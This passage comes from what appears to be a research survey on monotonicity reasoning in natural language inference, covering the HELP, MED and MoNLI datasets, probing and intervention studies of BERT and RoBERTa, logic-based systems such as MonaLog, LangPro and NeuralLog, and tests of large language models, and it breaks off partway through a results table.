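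A broken rule shows that at least one of the three labels is wrong under the strict standard, but not which one. Under a looser standard, all three may be reasonable. In another case, the premise is about two economists who studied accident claims. The model labelled the premise as entailing that "two qualified researchers" had looked into such claims, and it labelled the same sentence with "unqualified" as contradicting the "qualified" version. But it labelled the premise and the "unqualified" sentence neutral. Neutral is correct under the strict standard because the premise doesn't guarantee that the economists were qualified, so the entailment label was only a likely guess. MultiNLI permits such guesses because, as Blanck and colleagues note, its definition of entailment covers hypotheses that are "necessarily true or appropriate" given the premise.

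Newer encoders have not clearly improved on this test. ModernBERT, released in 2024, broke the second rule in 35% of cases, more often than the three older models, but it was the only one tested in its base size. LLMs can break an even simpler rule, that every sentence entails itself. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), one LLM did so for one of 180 mathematical statements. Its stated reason was that the two sentences convey the same information, so there can be no inference between them.

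## Is the fault in the training data or in the models?

The training data may explain the failures on MED and MoNLI, because MultiNLI has so few downward inferences that a model loses almost no accuracy by treating every context as upward. Alternatively, the models may be unable to learn how an operator affects a phrase elsewhere in the sentence, however many examples they see.

Researchers can test the two explanations by adding downward examples to the training data. If the data were the only problem, accuracy on downward pairs should rise without a drop on upward pairs, and the improvement should extend to new words and sentences. If models can't keep track of operators, the extra examples will mostly change which answer they give more often, so upward accuracy will fall as downward accuracy rises.

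### HELP: 36,000 extra pairs

*HELP* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) runs this test with a program that generates training pairs. The program starts from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammar and word senses, and works in four steps.

1. Select sentences that contain an operator such as "every", "no" or "if", or the words "and" or "or".
2. Find the operator's arguments in the parse and work out whether each is upward or downward.
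3. Replace a word in an argument with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, or delete a modifier or a phrase joined by "and" or "or". The direction of the context and the kind of change together determine the label.
4. Swap the two sentences to make a second pair, and label that too.

HELP has 21,192 downward pairs, 7,784 upward pairs, 1,105 non-monotone pairs and about 6,500 pairs that add or remove a phrase with "and" or "or". HELP's developers judged 146 of 500 sampled pairs unnatural, including one in which "You have no driving happening" entails "You have no driving experience". They kept such pairs because they wanted the dataset for training rather than testing.

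In the MED study, Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with and without HELP.

| MED pairs | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and HELP |
|---|---|---|
| All downward pairs | 22.8% | 70.3% |
| Downward, depends on word relations | 46.1% | 64.6% |
| Downward, other changes | 18.8% | 71.2% |
| Downward, with "or" | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| All upward pairs | 82.7% | 76.0% |
| Upward, with "or" | 4.2% | 32.3% |
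| Upward, because two operators cancel out | 74.2% | 28.7% |

The gain of 47.5 points on downward pairs is strong evidence that missing data caused much of the failure. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because always answering "entailment" would score 63.3% on those pairs.

The results on the smaller categories are more worrying. BERT lost 40 points on downward pairs with "or", where its earlier tendency to accept the shorter sentence had given the right answer. It also lost 45 points on double reversals, which a model would get wrong if it reversed the direction once whenever it found a downward operator. A model that had learned what operators do should have improved on all of the smaller categories, or at least not become worse.

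### The effect of the training mix

Yanaka and colleagues also trained BERT on between 50 and 5,000 HELP examples of a single direction. More upward examples made it better on upward pairs and worse on downward ones, and more downward examples had the opposite effect. This result alone is weak evidence about BERT's abilities. If every training example is downward, the more specific sentence always follows, so a model can fit the data without using the operator.

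In their next and more informative experiment, they kept the training set at 5,000 examples and varied the proportion of downward ones. Once these made up more than half, BERT did better on downward pairs than on upward pairs, and its upward accuracy kept falling as the proportion rose. Attending to the operator does help on a mixed set, so a model that had learned to do so should have handled both directions. The researchers concluded that accuracy depended on which direction was in the majority.

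The trade-off did not appear on the GLUE diagnostic set, where adding HELP to MultiNLI raised BERT's score from −67.5 to 29.8 on downward examples and from 50.4 to 67.0 on upward ones. A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and each category has only 30 examples. Yanaka and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI, which is over ten times the size of HELP, keeps the added HELP data from harming upward inference. On MED, it only partly prevented that harm.

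Adding HELP barely affected ordinary performance, as BERT's accuracy on matched MultiNLI pairs fell only from 84.6% to 84.4%. The kind of example mattered more than the number, since BERT's downward score on the GLUE set rose only to −49.3 when Yanaka and colleagues instead added 500,000 pairs from a dataset about multiple quantifiers, which has no word replacements.

Every model the researchers trained still failed on the same 68 problems from the GLUE set and FraCaS. In 44 of them, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow, as in "He is either in London or in Paris" and "He is in London". In 13 others, the hypothesis adds words and does follow. HELP has about 21,000 pairs of these two kinds, so the researchers doubt that a lack of examples is the cause. But they trained the models on HELP and MultiNLI together, and MultiNLI's much larger training set favors the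 opposite pattern.

### Fine-tuning on MoNLI

Geiger and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a narrower test. They divided MoNLI's 1,202 pairs with "not" by the noun involved, leaving 1,002 for training and 200 held out. The training pairs included nouns such as "person", "instrument" and "food", and the held-out pairs included "dog", "building" and "ball". To succeed, a model had to apply what it learned from one set of nouns to another, because it could not rely on memorising which answer goes with which two nouns under "not".

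They then took models already trained on SNLI, trained them further on these pairs, and kept the version with the highest average of its SNLI and MoNLI scores.

| Model | "Not" pairs, before | Held-out "not" pairs, after | SNLI, before | SNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 22.9% | 95.5% | 78.9% | 65.9% |
| BiLSTM | 37.9% | 93.5% | 81.6% | 74.6% |
| ESIM | 39.4% | 96.2% | 87.9% | 56.9% |
| BERT | 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

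All four models learned to reverse the inference for nouns they had never seen under "not" in training, and BERT's SNLI score barely dropped. Even without SNLI training, BERT scored 96.7% after general pretraining on text and training on the MoNLI pairs. Without any pretraining it scored 62.3%, so most of its information about which noun is more general came from ordinary text.

These results suggest that the fault is in the training data, while the trade-off on MED suggests that it is in the models. Much of the disagreement comes from how much a model must do to pass each test. In the MoNLI experiment, "not" applied to the replaced noun in every new training pair and every held-out pair. A model could pass by learning to reverse its answer whenever "not" appears, without working out which words "not" applies to. CBOW must have done something like this, because it has no information about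 word order. The held-out set is also narrow, as 152 of its 200 pairs involve "dog" or "building".

MED has dozens of operators, some of which treat their two arguments differently, and many of its pairs add or remove whole phrases. Rozanova and colleagues took a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, trained it further on HELP, and tested that one model on both sets, which makes the comparison clearer.

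| Test | Before HELP | After HELP |
|---|---|---|
| MoNLI, without "not" | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| MoNLI, with "not" | 5.3% | 98.7% |
| MED, upward | 82.1% | 64.5% |
| MED, downward | 25.8% | 86.3% |

The same training taught RoBERTa to handle both directions when the only operator was "not". On MED, however, it improved on one direction and got worse on the other, and its new upward score is no better than it would get by rejecting every upward pair (65.5%). RoBERTa also lost about 11 points on MultiNLI. BERT had lost almost nothing when trained on HELP and MultiNLI together, so RoBERTa's loss probably comes from training on HELP alone at the end.

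### Testing for a general rule

In *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) generated sentences from a small grammar so that they could control exactly which combinations of quantifier and wording change a model had already seen. Neither HELP nor MoNLI does this. They used four upward quantifiers ("some", "a few", "at least three", "more than three"), four downward ones ("no", "few", "at most three", "less than three") and seven kinds of change, such as replacing "dogs" with "animals" or adding "small". Half the pairs were entailments, so guessing would score 50%. A theorem prover confirmed the labels.

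They trained three networks on these pairs: BERT, an LSTM, which reads the words in order, and a TreeLSTM, which combines them along the parse tree. The first test used new combinations of quantifiers and changes. In training, the networks saw one quantifier with every kind of change, and every quantifier with one kind of change. For example, a network trained on "Several dogs ran", "Some small dogs ran" and their entailments should be able to work out that "Several small dogs ran" entails "Several dogs ran".

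BERT scored about 75% on the unseen combinations, and the other two models were at chance. When the team added all the changes for just one more upward quantifier and one more downward quantifier, BERT reached 100%. It had evidently learned to sort the remaining quantifiers into the right groups.

But the skill depended on word position. Accuracy dropped sharply for all three networks when both sentences began with an extra adverb, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", although the adverb doesn't affect the inference. It also dropped with an opening phrase such as "near the shore", and when the change was in the object instead of the subject. The researchers suggest that the networks were relying on the first few words.

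Another test used quantifiers inside relative clauses. "Some dogs ran" has depth 1, "Some animals which chased some dogs ran" has depth 2, and each additional relative clause adds one. The networks were trained on sentences of depths 1 and 2.

| Depth of test sentences | BERT | LSTM | TreeLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (seen in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 (seen in training) | 100% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
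| 3 | 75.2% | 75.4% | 86.4% |
| 4 | 55.0% | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 45.8% | 48.4% |

All three models partly handled one extra level but scored near chance at the second. BERT's score at depth 3 varied by about ten points between training runs. The low scores at greater depths are weak evidence against the models, because people would also struggle with sentences like "Some elephant no rabbit which touched a few dogs hit rushed", which is a depth-3 example.

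The failure on the reverse test is harder to attribute to the training data. When the networks trained only on depth 3, they scored close to 100% on new depth-3 pairs but were at chance on depths 1 and 2. They could label the elephant sentence but not "Some dogs ran". Someone who had worked out the first by following the rules would find the second trivial. In a further test, the networks trained on the simple sentences and some combinations of embedded quantifiers, and were then tested on the remaining combinations. BERT scored slightly above chance, and the other two did not.

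Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion with similar material. They generated eight small datasets, called fragments. Six cover basic logic: negation, "and" and "or", quantifiers, counting, conditionals and comparatives. For example, "Dave has only visited Israel" contradicts "Dave didn't visit Israel". The other two cover monotonicity. One uses five quantifiers and at most one relative clause, and the other uses 14 quantifiers and up to three relative clauses.

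They first tested a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, then trained it further on 50 to 3,000 examples from a fragment. For each number of examples, they tried several training settings and kept the model with the highest average of its fragment and benchmark scores. They call this method lossless inoculation, and Geiger and colleagues later used it on MoNLI.

| Model | Logic, before | Logic, after | Monotonicity, before | Monotonicity, after | Points lost on MultiNLI |
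|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.3% | 98.0% | 62.8% | 97.8% | 1.3 |
| ESIM | 44.3% | 86.4% | 62.8% | 96.5% | 5.9 |
| Decomposable Attention | 42.1% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 93.5% | 6.7 |

The "before" scores for ESIM and Decomposable Attention come from versions trained on SNLI, so their comparisons are approximate. Guessing would score about a third, and a simple network trained on the monotonicity fragments and given only the hypothesis scored 56.7%, so BERT's 62.8% before retraining was a weak result. After a few minutes of extra training, BERT was almost perfect on both groups.

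Decomposable Attention could not learn comparatives. The fault here is clearly in the model, which ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "John is taller than Erik" from "Erik is taller than John".

The test sentences came from the same generator as the training sentences, so their structure was rarely unfamiliar. Richardson and colleagues leave open how far the learning extends beyond a fragment, and later results suggest that it varies. After Rozanova and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the easier monotonicity fragment, it scored 74.5% on MED's upward pairs and 65.7% on its downward pairs. After training on both fragments, it scored 50% on both halves of MoNLI, and its MED scores were close to those of a program that always answers "entailment". The training run may have failed, but the result shows that more fragment data does not guarantee a better model.

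Missing data explains why models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI ignored "not", since about a thousand examples were enough to correct the error, but it does not explain why an adverb at the start of a sentence disrupted an inference that BERT had learned perfectly. In these experiments, extra data mostly taught the networks to handle sentences structured like the new examples.

### Changing the model or the task

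If networks have trouble working out which words an operator applies to, one remedy is to give them the parse. Bowman's small 2013 network already combined words in the order set by the grammar, so it joined "no" with "dog" before adding the verb. Chen (2021) applied the idea to MED in *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning*. Chen's network builds a representation of each phrase from its parts, giving more weight to the parts most relevant to the sentence, and then compares the two sentences.

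Trained on HELP and a fifth of MultiNLI, Chen's tree-based network scored 81.4% on MED's upward pairs and 74.5% on its downward pairs, about five and four points higher than BERT trained on HELP and all of MultiNLI. This is a good result for a much smaller network without BERT's pretraining. But Chen used less of MultiNLI and removed its contradiction pairs, a label MED does not use, so the gain could come from the data as well as from the tree structure.

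To test how much the tree contributes, Chen replaced it with an ordinary LSTM. With training on HELP alone, overall accuracy on MED fell from 66.0% to 49.5%. With the better training mix, the reported drop is from 75.7% to 58.6%, but all four scores in that row are identical to those of the full network trained only on MultiNLI, so they may be a copying error. The depth experiment provides some independent evidence that the tree helps, because the TreeLSTM beat BERT by 11 points at depth 3, though it had no such advantage at depths 4 and 5.

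Rozanova and colleagues changed the task instead. They replaced the relevant noun in HELP's sentences with "x" and trained models to classify each context as upward or downward. For example, "Every x laughed" is downward and "Some x are allergic to wheat" is upward. RoBERTa did this almost perfectly on new contexts, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 97.6. They then trained the same model on HELP's sentence pairs, expecting the earlier training on contexts to help.

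Also training RoBERTa to label the direction of a context hardly helped. Compared with training on HELP's pairs alone, the extra step raised overall accuracy from 96.5% to 98.1% on MoNLI but lowered it from 77.4% to 76.4% on MED. It reduced the loss of accuracy on SNLI from about 19 points to 11, but slightly increased the loss on MultiNLI. Being able to label a context's direction is evidently not enough to make a model use that information when it compares two sentences. HELP's pairs may also have taught RoBERTa most of what the extra task could.

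### Probes: what a model's representations contain

Test scores show which answers a model gives but not how it computes them. For each word in a sentence, an encoder produces a list of numbers, called a vector, at each layer. A probe is a small classifier used to predict some property from these vectors while the model stays fixed. If a simple probe can predict whether a noun is in a downward context, the vectors must contain information about that context's direction.

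A flexible enough probe could succeed by memorising its training examples, so researchers also train it on a control task with random labels. Selectivity is the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. High accuracy on both tasks is evidence only that the probe can memorise.

Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, probed for the direction of the context and the relation between the two nouns, which together determine a monotonicity label. They put pairs of nouns into sentences with a gap, such as "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast", and let no context or noun pair appear in both the probe's training and test data. The table gives the accuracy of the most selective probe. Always choosing the most common answer would score about 51% for direction and 40% for the noun relation.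 BART is another pretrained model of the same period.

| Model | Direction of context | Relation between nouns | Accuracy on MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI | 59% | 84% | 46.1% |
| The same, then HELP | 84% | 76% | 78.2% |
| BART, trained on MultiNLI | 70% | 64% | 46.5% |
| The same, then HELP | 73% | 70% | 77.2% |

RoBERTa's vectors contained a lot of information about which noun was more general but little about whether the context was upward or downward monotone. This matches its results on MoNLI, where its answers reflected the relation between the nouns but not the effect of "not". Training on HELP raised the figure for context direction by 25 points, so the additional data changed what the vectors encode as well as which answer the model favours.

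BART fits this account less well. Its MED accuracy rose by about 31 points after training on HELP, as much as RoBERTa's, but the probe's accuracy on direction rose by only three points. BART may have stored the information in a form that a simple probe could not detect, or it may already have had enough of it and learned to use it. For a BERT trained on SNLI, the probe's accuracy on direction was 73% both before and after training on HELP, and the model's MED score did not improve. But a model listed under the same name scored only 41% on SNLI itself in the team's other study, so this BERT may be faulty.

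A probe can find information that the model never uses. When Geiger and colleagues probed their fine-tuned BERT, they could predict both the noun relation and the final answer from almost every location they tested, including the first layer's vectors for the two nouns. These results did not show which vectors, if any, BERT relied on.

### Interchange interventions: what a model uses

To find out, Geiger and colleagues changed the vectors while BERT was running. They began by writing down a procedure that solves MoNLI perfectly:

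1. Work out which of the two nouns is more general, and store this relation.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the stored relation.
3. Answer "entailment" or "neutral" according to the result.

If BERT works this way, one of its vectors should store the relation, and replacing that vector should have a predictable effect. Suppose both sentences of one pair contain "not", and "trees" in the premise becomes "elms" in the hypothesis. The hypothesis noun is more specific, but "not" reverses the direction of entailment, so the answer is "entailment". In a second pair, "pugs" becomes "dogs", so the hypothesis noun is more general.

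An interchange intervention copies the vector from BERT's run on the second pair into the same place in its run on the first. If that vector stores the noun relation, BERT should process the first pair as if its hypothesis had the more general noun. The "not" still reverses the relation, so the answer should change to "neutral". If the two pairs have the same noun relation, the answer should stay the same.

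The team considered the vectors for the premise noun, the hypothesis noun and a special marker at the start of the input at each of BERT's 12 layers, which gave 36 places to test. Testing them all fully would have taken too much computing, so they sampled each one and chose the most promising, the hypothesis noun at layer 3. They then ran about seven million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of MoNLI examples.

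They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap between any two members had the predicted effect. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. Together they contain 245 of MoNLI's 2,678 examples, or about 9%. If each swap had produced a random answer, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would have been less than one hundred-millionth.

This is better evidence than a probe can provide, because the swaps changed BERT's answers as the procedure predicts. For those examples, BERT used something like a stored noun relation and then combined it with "not". However, random answers are easy to beat, because a network tends to treat similar sentences alike. The largest group also contains only 13 of MoNLI's 69 more specific nouns, so it is far from a random sample.

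The 9% is a minimum because the team searched only one place thoroughly, used a quick method that could miss larger groups, and assumed that BERT stores the relation in the same place for every example. BERT may follow the procedure more widely, or it may use several narrower rules that give the same results as the procedure on groups of similar nouns. Its 90% accuracy on the held-out pairs is compatible with both explanations.

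## How much of SICK can monotonicity rules solve on their own?

Programmers can also write the monotonicity rules by hand instead of relying on a network to learn them. Hu and colleagues built MonaLog to see how well the simplest such program would do on SICK. They used a small part of the dataset to decide which sentence structures it had to handle, but MonaLog does not learn from labelled pairs.

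### MonaLog: search for the hypothesis

MonaLog rewrites the premise in every way its rules allow and checks whether the hypothesis is among the results.

1. Simplify the grammar. Passive sentences become active, and "There is no man singing" becomes "No man is singing".
2. Parse the premise and mark each word and phrase as upward or downward.
3. Collect word relations. MonaLog takes a relation from WordNet only if both words occur in the pair, which keeps out many irrelevant senses of words like "bank". Hu and colleagues added the ranking of quantifiers and some opposites, such as "up" and "down", by hand.
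4. Generate new sentences. In an upward position, MonaLog puts in a more general word or drops a modifier. In a downward position, it does the reverse. It also generates contradictions, for example by swapping "some" and "no" or negating the verb.
5. Look for the hypothesis among the new sentences, and repeat the process on the entailed ones if it isn't there. By default, MonaLog stops after two replacements and answers "neutral".

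In one SICK pair, the premise describes a schoolgirl on a crowded train, and the hypothesis replaces "schoolgirl" with "girl". MonaLog marks "schoolgirl" as upward, meaning a more general term can replace it, and finds in WordNet that a schoolgirl is a kind of girl. That one replacement produces the hypothesis, so MonaLog labels the pair "entailment". The chain of sentences is also a proof that anyone can read. If the premise and hypothesis are swapped, no rule turns "girl" into "schoolgirl", so MonaLog labels the pair "neutral".

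The table shows MonaLog's results on the original labels and on the partly corrected ones. For a given label, precision is the share of MonaLog's predictions of that label that match the gold label. Recall is the share of pairs with that gold label that MonaLog identified.

| Label | Precision, original | Recall, original | Precision, corrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 97.8% | 46.7% | 98.5% | 50.5% |
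| Contradiction | 80.1% | 70.2% | 95.0% | 73.6% |
| Neutral | 73.4% | 95.0% | 76.2% | 98.6% |
| Average of the three | 83.8% | 70.7% | 89.9% | 74.2% |

MonaLog's accuracy on SICK was 77.2% with the original labels and 81.7% with the corrected ones. About 54 of the 77 points on the original labels come from neutral pairs, which MonaLog gets right by failing to find a proof. Monotonicity rules, with some help from grammar and negation rules, correctly identify only about 55% of SICK's entailments and contradictions.

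The corrected labels improve MonaLog's results mostly on contradictions, because both the labels and MonaLog are based on the assumption that the two sentences describe the same event. Some of this gain may be circular, since members of Hu's team decided the corrected labels and also tuned MonaLog to them.

Hu and colleagues then combined MonaLog with BERT, keeping MonaLog's entailments and contradictions and using BERT to label the rest. On the corrected labels, the combination scored 86.0%, against 85.0% for BERT alone. On the original labels, it scored 85.4%, below BERT's 86.7%, probably because MonaLog's labels replaced BERT's on pairs that SICK's workers had labeled neutral.

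The sentences that MonaLog generates during its search also make useful training data. Hu and colleagues checked 100 of the resulting pairs and found ten unnatural ones but no wrong labels. Adding about 42,000 such pairs to the corrected training set raised BERT's score from 85.0% to 86.5%. The score reached 87.5% when MonaLog classified pairs first and BERT defaulted to "neutral" whenever its confidence was low.

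### LangPro: search for a counterexample

LangPro, a theorem prover by Lasha Abzianidze, searches for a situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false. If every attempt ends in an inconsistency, the premise entails the hypothesis. To test for contradiction, it also searches for a situation in which both sentences are true.

*Learning as Abduction* (Abzianidze, 2020) gives an example in which the premise is that a boy cradles a hedgehog and the hypothesis is that a person holds an animal. The hypothesis can be false only if the boy is not a person, the hedgehog is not an animal, or cradling is not holding. LangPro's word relations rule out all three, which completes the proof.

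LangPro has about 80 rules, according to Abzianidze (2017). They cover passives, adjectives, prepositions and verbs of belief as well as monotonicity. LangPro can also reason from several premises at once, which MonaLog doesn't attempt.

The next table compares logic-based programs on SICK's original labels. Precision and recall cover entailment and contradiction together. MonaLog's precision and recall are estimates from its results for each label, and the other figures come from Abzianidze's 2020 paper. The last row is the program from *Acquisition of Phrase Correspondences using Natural Deduction Proofs*, which also learns from SICK's training pairs.

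| Program | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonaLog | about 89% | about 55% | 77.2% |
| LangPro, 2015 | 98.0% | 58.1% | 81.4% |
| LangPro, 2020, without learning | 97.6% | 62.2% | 83.0% |
| LangPro, 2020, with learning | 94.3% | 67.9% | 84.4% |
| Phrase correspondences, 2018 | 84.2% | 77.3% | 84.3% |

According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), the last two programs are the only logic-based ones to match human performance on SICK, about 84%. The 2018 program finds more of the inferences than the other, but the share of its findings that are false is nearly three times as large.

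LangPro learns word relations by running its prover backwards. When SICK labels a pair as an entailment and LangPro can't prove it, the program looks for a small set of word relations that would complete the proof. Abzianidze judged only 27% of the 312 learned relations correct, while 29% were wrong, 29% had the direction reversed and 16% held only in some contexts. One of the wrong relations is that every person is a man, which LangPro learned from a pair where SICK labels someone drilling a hole as entailing a man drilling a hole. Accuracy still rose by 1.4 points, but part of that gain may come from matching SICK's labels rather than from better word knowledge.

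### NeuralLog: a network for the paraphrases

MonaLog fails when the two sentences differ in structure in ways its grammar rules do not cover. *NeuralLog* describes a program that keeps the monotonicity rules and uses a neural network to handle these structural differences. At each step of the search, NeuralLog can replace a word, add or drop a modifier, or exchange a phrase for a paraphrase.

To find paraphrases, NeuralLog cuts both sentences into phrases and passes each pair of phrases to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT trained to recognise paraphrases. It accepts any pair that ALBERT gives a probability above 0.85, such as "tall man" and "man who is tall", which get 0.98. Another network measures how close each new sentence is to the hypothesis, so the search can follow the most promising ones. For example, NeuralLog can start with a motorcyclist with a red helmet riding a blue motorcycle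 "down the road", drop the helmet and the colour, then paraphrase the rest to reach a motorcyclist riding a motorbike "along a roadway".

NeuralLog scores 90.3% on SICK, but 71.4% without its paraphrase network and 74.7% without its monotonicity rules, so neither part does well alone. The score without the network is lower than MonaLog's, perhaps because MonaLog has hand-written rules for passives, while NeuralLog relies on the network to handle them.

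The paraphrase step loses the guarantee of validity that made the proofs attractive. For example, NeuralLog accepted "holding fishing poles" and "holding tools used for fishing" as paraphrases. Replacing the first phrase with the second is valid in the sentence where NeuralLog did it, but only because the context is upward monotone and the second phrase is more general. The same replacement would be invalid under negation, since men who are not holding fishing poles may still be holding a net.

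On MED, which tests many operators, NeuralLog scored 91.4% on upward pairs and 93.9% on downward ones, compared with 76.0% and 70.3% for BERT trained on MultiNLI and HELP. NeuralLog's overall score of 93.4% implies that it also got nearly all the non-monotone pairs right. Unlike all the retrained encoders tested on MED, it shows no trade-off between the two directions. The result is good evidence that a program can find the operators and their scope in ordinary sentences, but weaker evidence about inference in general, because most of MED's labels come from the same calculus that NeuralLog applies.

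### What SICK requires besides monotonicity

Paraphrase is the largest gap in what monotonicity rules cover. Hu and colleagues attribute MonaLog's low recall to it, and NeuralLog loses 19 points without its network, which is consistent with their explanation.

Missing knowledge also causes errors. NeuralLog missed an entailment because it could not connect "a man doing a bicycle trick" with "the cyclist". Other errors come from confusing word senses. MonaLog inferred that a crying man is screaming, which is wrong when "cry" means to shed tears. In *Solving Textual Entailment with the Theorem Prover for Natural Language*, Abzianidze traces most of LangPro's rare false proofs to wrong word senses or doubtful gold labels.

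All these programs also depend on a correct parse. NeuralLog's parser split a sentence about a "black, red, white and pink dress" into two trees, so the proof failed.

SICK's labels are also inconsistent. It labels a pair about folding and unfolding a tortilla neutral. At least 19 test pairs that swap "man" for "woman" are also neutral, but at least 17 others are contradictions, so no consistent rule about whether the sentences describe the same person can match both groups. Not all of MonaLog's errors are due to SICK, however. MonaLog labeled a pair a contradiction when one sentence said a herd of caribou was not crossing a road and the other said a herd of deer was crossing a street. SICK's neutral label is correct because the deer need not be caribou.

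Hu and colleagues presented MonaLog's 77.2% on SICK as the minimum a logical program should achieve, while Torres-Moreno and colleagues read it as a sign of the upper limit that monotonicity-based systems approach. LangPro's and NeuralLog's higher scores fit Hu and colleagues' reading better, but both programs exceeded 77.2% mainly by adding things other than monotonicity.

### Formulas written by a language model

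An LLM might supply the missing paraphrases and knowledge by translating sentences into logic for a prover to check. *In the Mood for Inference* (Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds, 2025) reports a pilot study of this approach with Zephyr, an open seven-billion-parameter model chosen because its code and training data are public.

They compared three prompts. The first asked only for a label. The second asked for a logical formula for each sentence and then a label, and the third also asked for relevant word knowledge as formulas. They passed the formulas to Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, to see whether its answers were better than Zephyr's. They didn't use SICK, but one of their six test sets combines MED with the monotonicity fragments by Richardson and colleagues. The table gives the share of pairs in that set that each method labeled correctly, leaving out formulas that Prover9 couldn't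 process.

| Prompt | Who answers | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Zephyr | 58.3% | 34.8% |
| Formulas | Zephyr | 46.8% | 47.8% |
| Formulas | Prover9 | 16.7% | 90.9% |
| Formulas and word knowledge | Zephyr | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Formulas and word knowledge | Prover9 | 50.0% | 54.6% |

Averaged over the two labels, every method scores between 46% and 54%, about what guessing would give. The prover's 90.9% isn't evidence of skill, because it answers "non-entailment" whenever it can't find a proof, which happened often. Noble and colleagues suspect that the two formulas frequently had nothing to connect them, for instance because Zephyr named the same predicate differently in each.

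Word knowledge supplied the connections, but it also led to false proofs. The prompts may have encouraged this, since a worked example for the lexical test set included the axiom that whatever has something also "wavers on" it. The example used this axiom to get from a butterfly that has wings to one that wavers on them.

Across the six test sets, asking Zephyr for formulas usually improved its own answers, even though the prover often derived the wrong label from those formulas. Noble and colleagues conclude from these results that the LLM reasons unreliably and that the prover cannot compensate for a poor translation.

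Newer models translate text into logic much better, at least when the text is written like a logic problem. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested five recent LLMs on four sets of such problems. Translating the whole problem for Prover9 averaged 97.2% on ProofWriter but only 77.5% on FOLIO, whose problems experts wrote in more varied language, because one bad formula can make a whole proof fail. Canoğlu and Qara therefore had the LLM propose a proof in steps, kept the steps that Prover9 could verify, and used them only where the LLM had answered "uncertain". This raised the FOLIO average to 88.4%. They did not test SNLI or MultiNLI, which in their view lack the explicit logical structure that the method needs.

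### Coverage on freer text

Logical programs are useful because their positive answers are reliable and come with a proof. Someone checking a summary against its source could accept whatever LangPro proves and have a person check the rest. On SICK, this would settle about 60% of the entailments and contradictions, and about one proof in 40 would be wrong.

The share is likely to be far smaller on MultiNLI, whose hypotheses are rarely small edits of the premise. Even with SNLI's captions, the parser used in *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools* (2020), which accepts only a restricted form of English, could process only 7% of the development pairs. Rules that rewrote the sentences raised this to 17%. When both sentences fitted the restricted grammar without rewriting, every entailment the prover reported was correct.

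Feng and Bikakis tested a program that can process nearly every sentence pair in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (October 2026). It parses each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, then uses fixed rules to turn the graph into short statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". For example, "No cute dog chases a cat" becomes not ("cute dog" and "dog chase cat").

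A small neural network then may link each hypothesis statement that has no exact match to one premise statement that entails or contradicts it, such as "dog runs" for "dog moves". A logic solver derives the label from the formulas and the links. The training data has no labelled links, so the solver computes which label each candidate set of links would produce, and training favours the sets that give the gold label.

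The table compares this program with an earlier version whose links were not trained and with a plain classifier that uses the same small network to process whole sentences.

| Test data | Trained links and solver | Untrained links and solver | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 84.2% | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| SNLI | 78.2% | 51.9% | 85.2% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 61.4% | 53.3% | 79.1% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 62.0% | 53.5% | 80.3% |

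The plain classifier scores higher on every test set, by three points on SICK and about 18 on MultiNLI. To find out why, Feng and Bikakis examined 500 errors from each test set. The formulas had lost or distorted part of the meaning in 36% of the SICK errors, 54% of the SNLI errors and 87–89% of the MultiNLI errors. In one MultiNLI pair, a credit union pays nine percent interest in the premise and one hundred percent in the hypothesis. The formulas reduced both to "percentage entity interest", and the program labelled the pair "entailment". The audit doesn't show that these faults caused each error, but better links could not have restored the missing numbers.

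The program also fails on some inferences central to monotonicity, because its links run only from the premise to the hypothesis. For example, "The man is not exercising" contradicts "A man is doing pull-ups" because pull-ups are exercise, but that link runs from the hypothesis to the premise, so the program answered "neutral". For the same reason, it can't infer "No poodle barked" from "No dog barked", however many examples it trains on.

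## Do large language models make the same mistakes?

In 2023, LLMs got many of MED's inferences wrong, including ones that untrained people found easy. Later models solve some related problems with "all", "no" and "not" almost perfectly. But they fail in other ways, though some of these failures come from how researchers worded or scored the test.

### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on MED

In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) tested models on 200 pairs from MED, half labelled entailment and half neutral. They gave the models no worked examples and asked whether the second text was true, false or neutral given the first. Three crowdworkers also judged each pair, and the human scores are based on their majority answer.

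| | People | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment pairs labelled "entailment" | 89% | 25% | 43% | 70% | 36% |
| Neutral pairs labelled "neutral" | 94% | 28% | 42% | 56% | 35% |
| Neutral pairs labelled "neutral" or "contradiction" | 95% | 78% | 63% | 67% | 54% |

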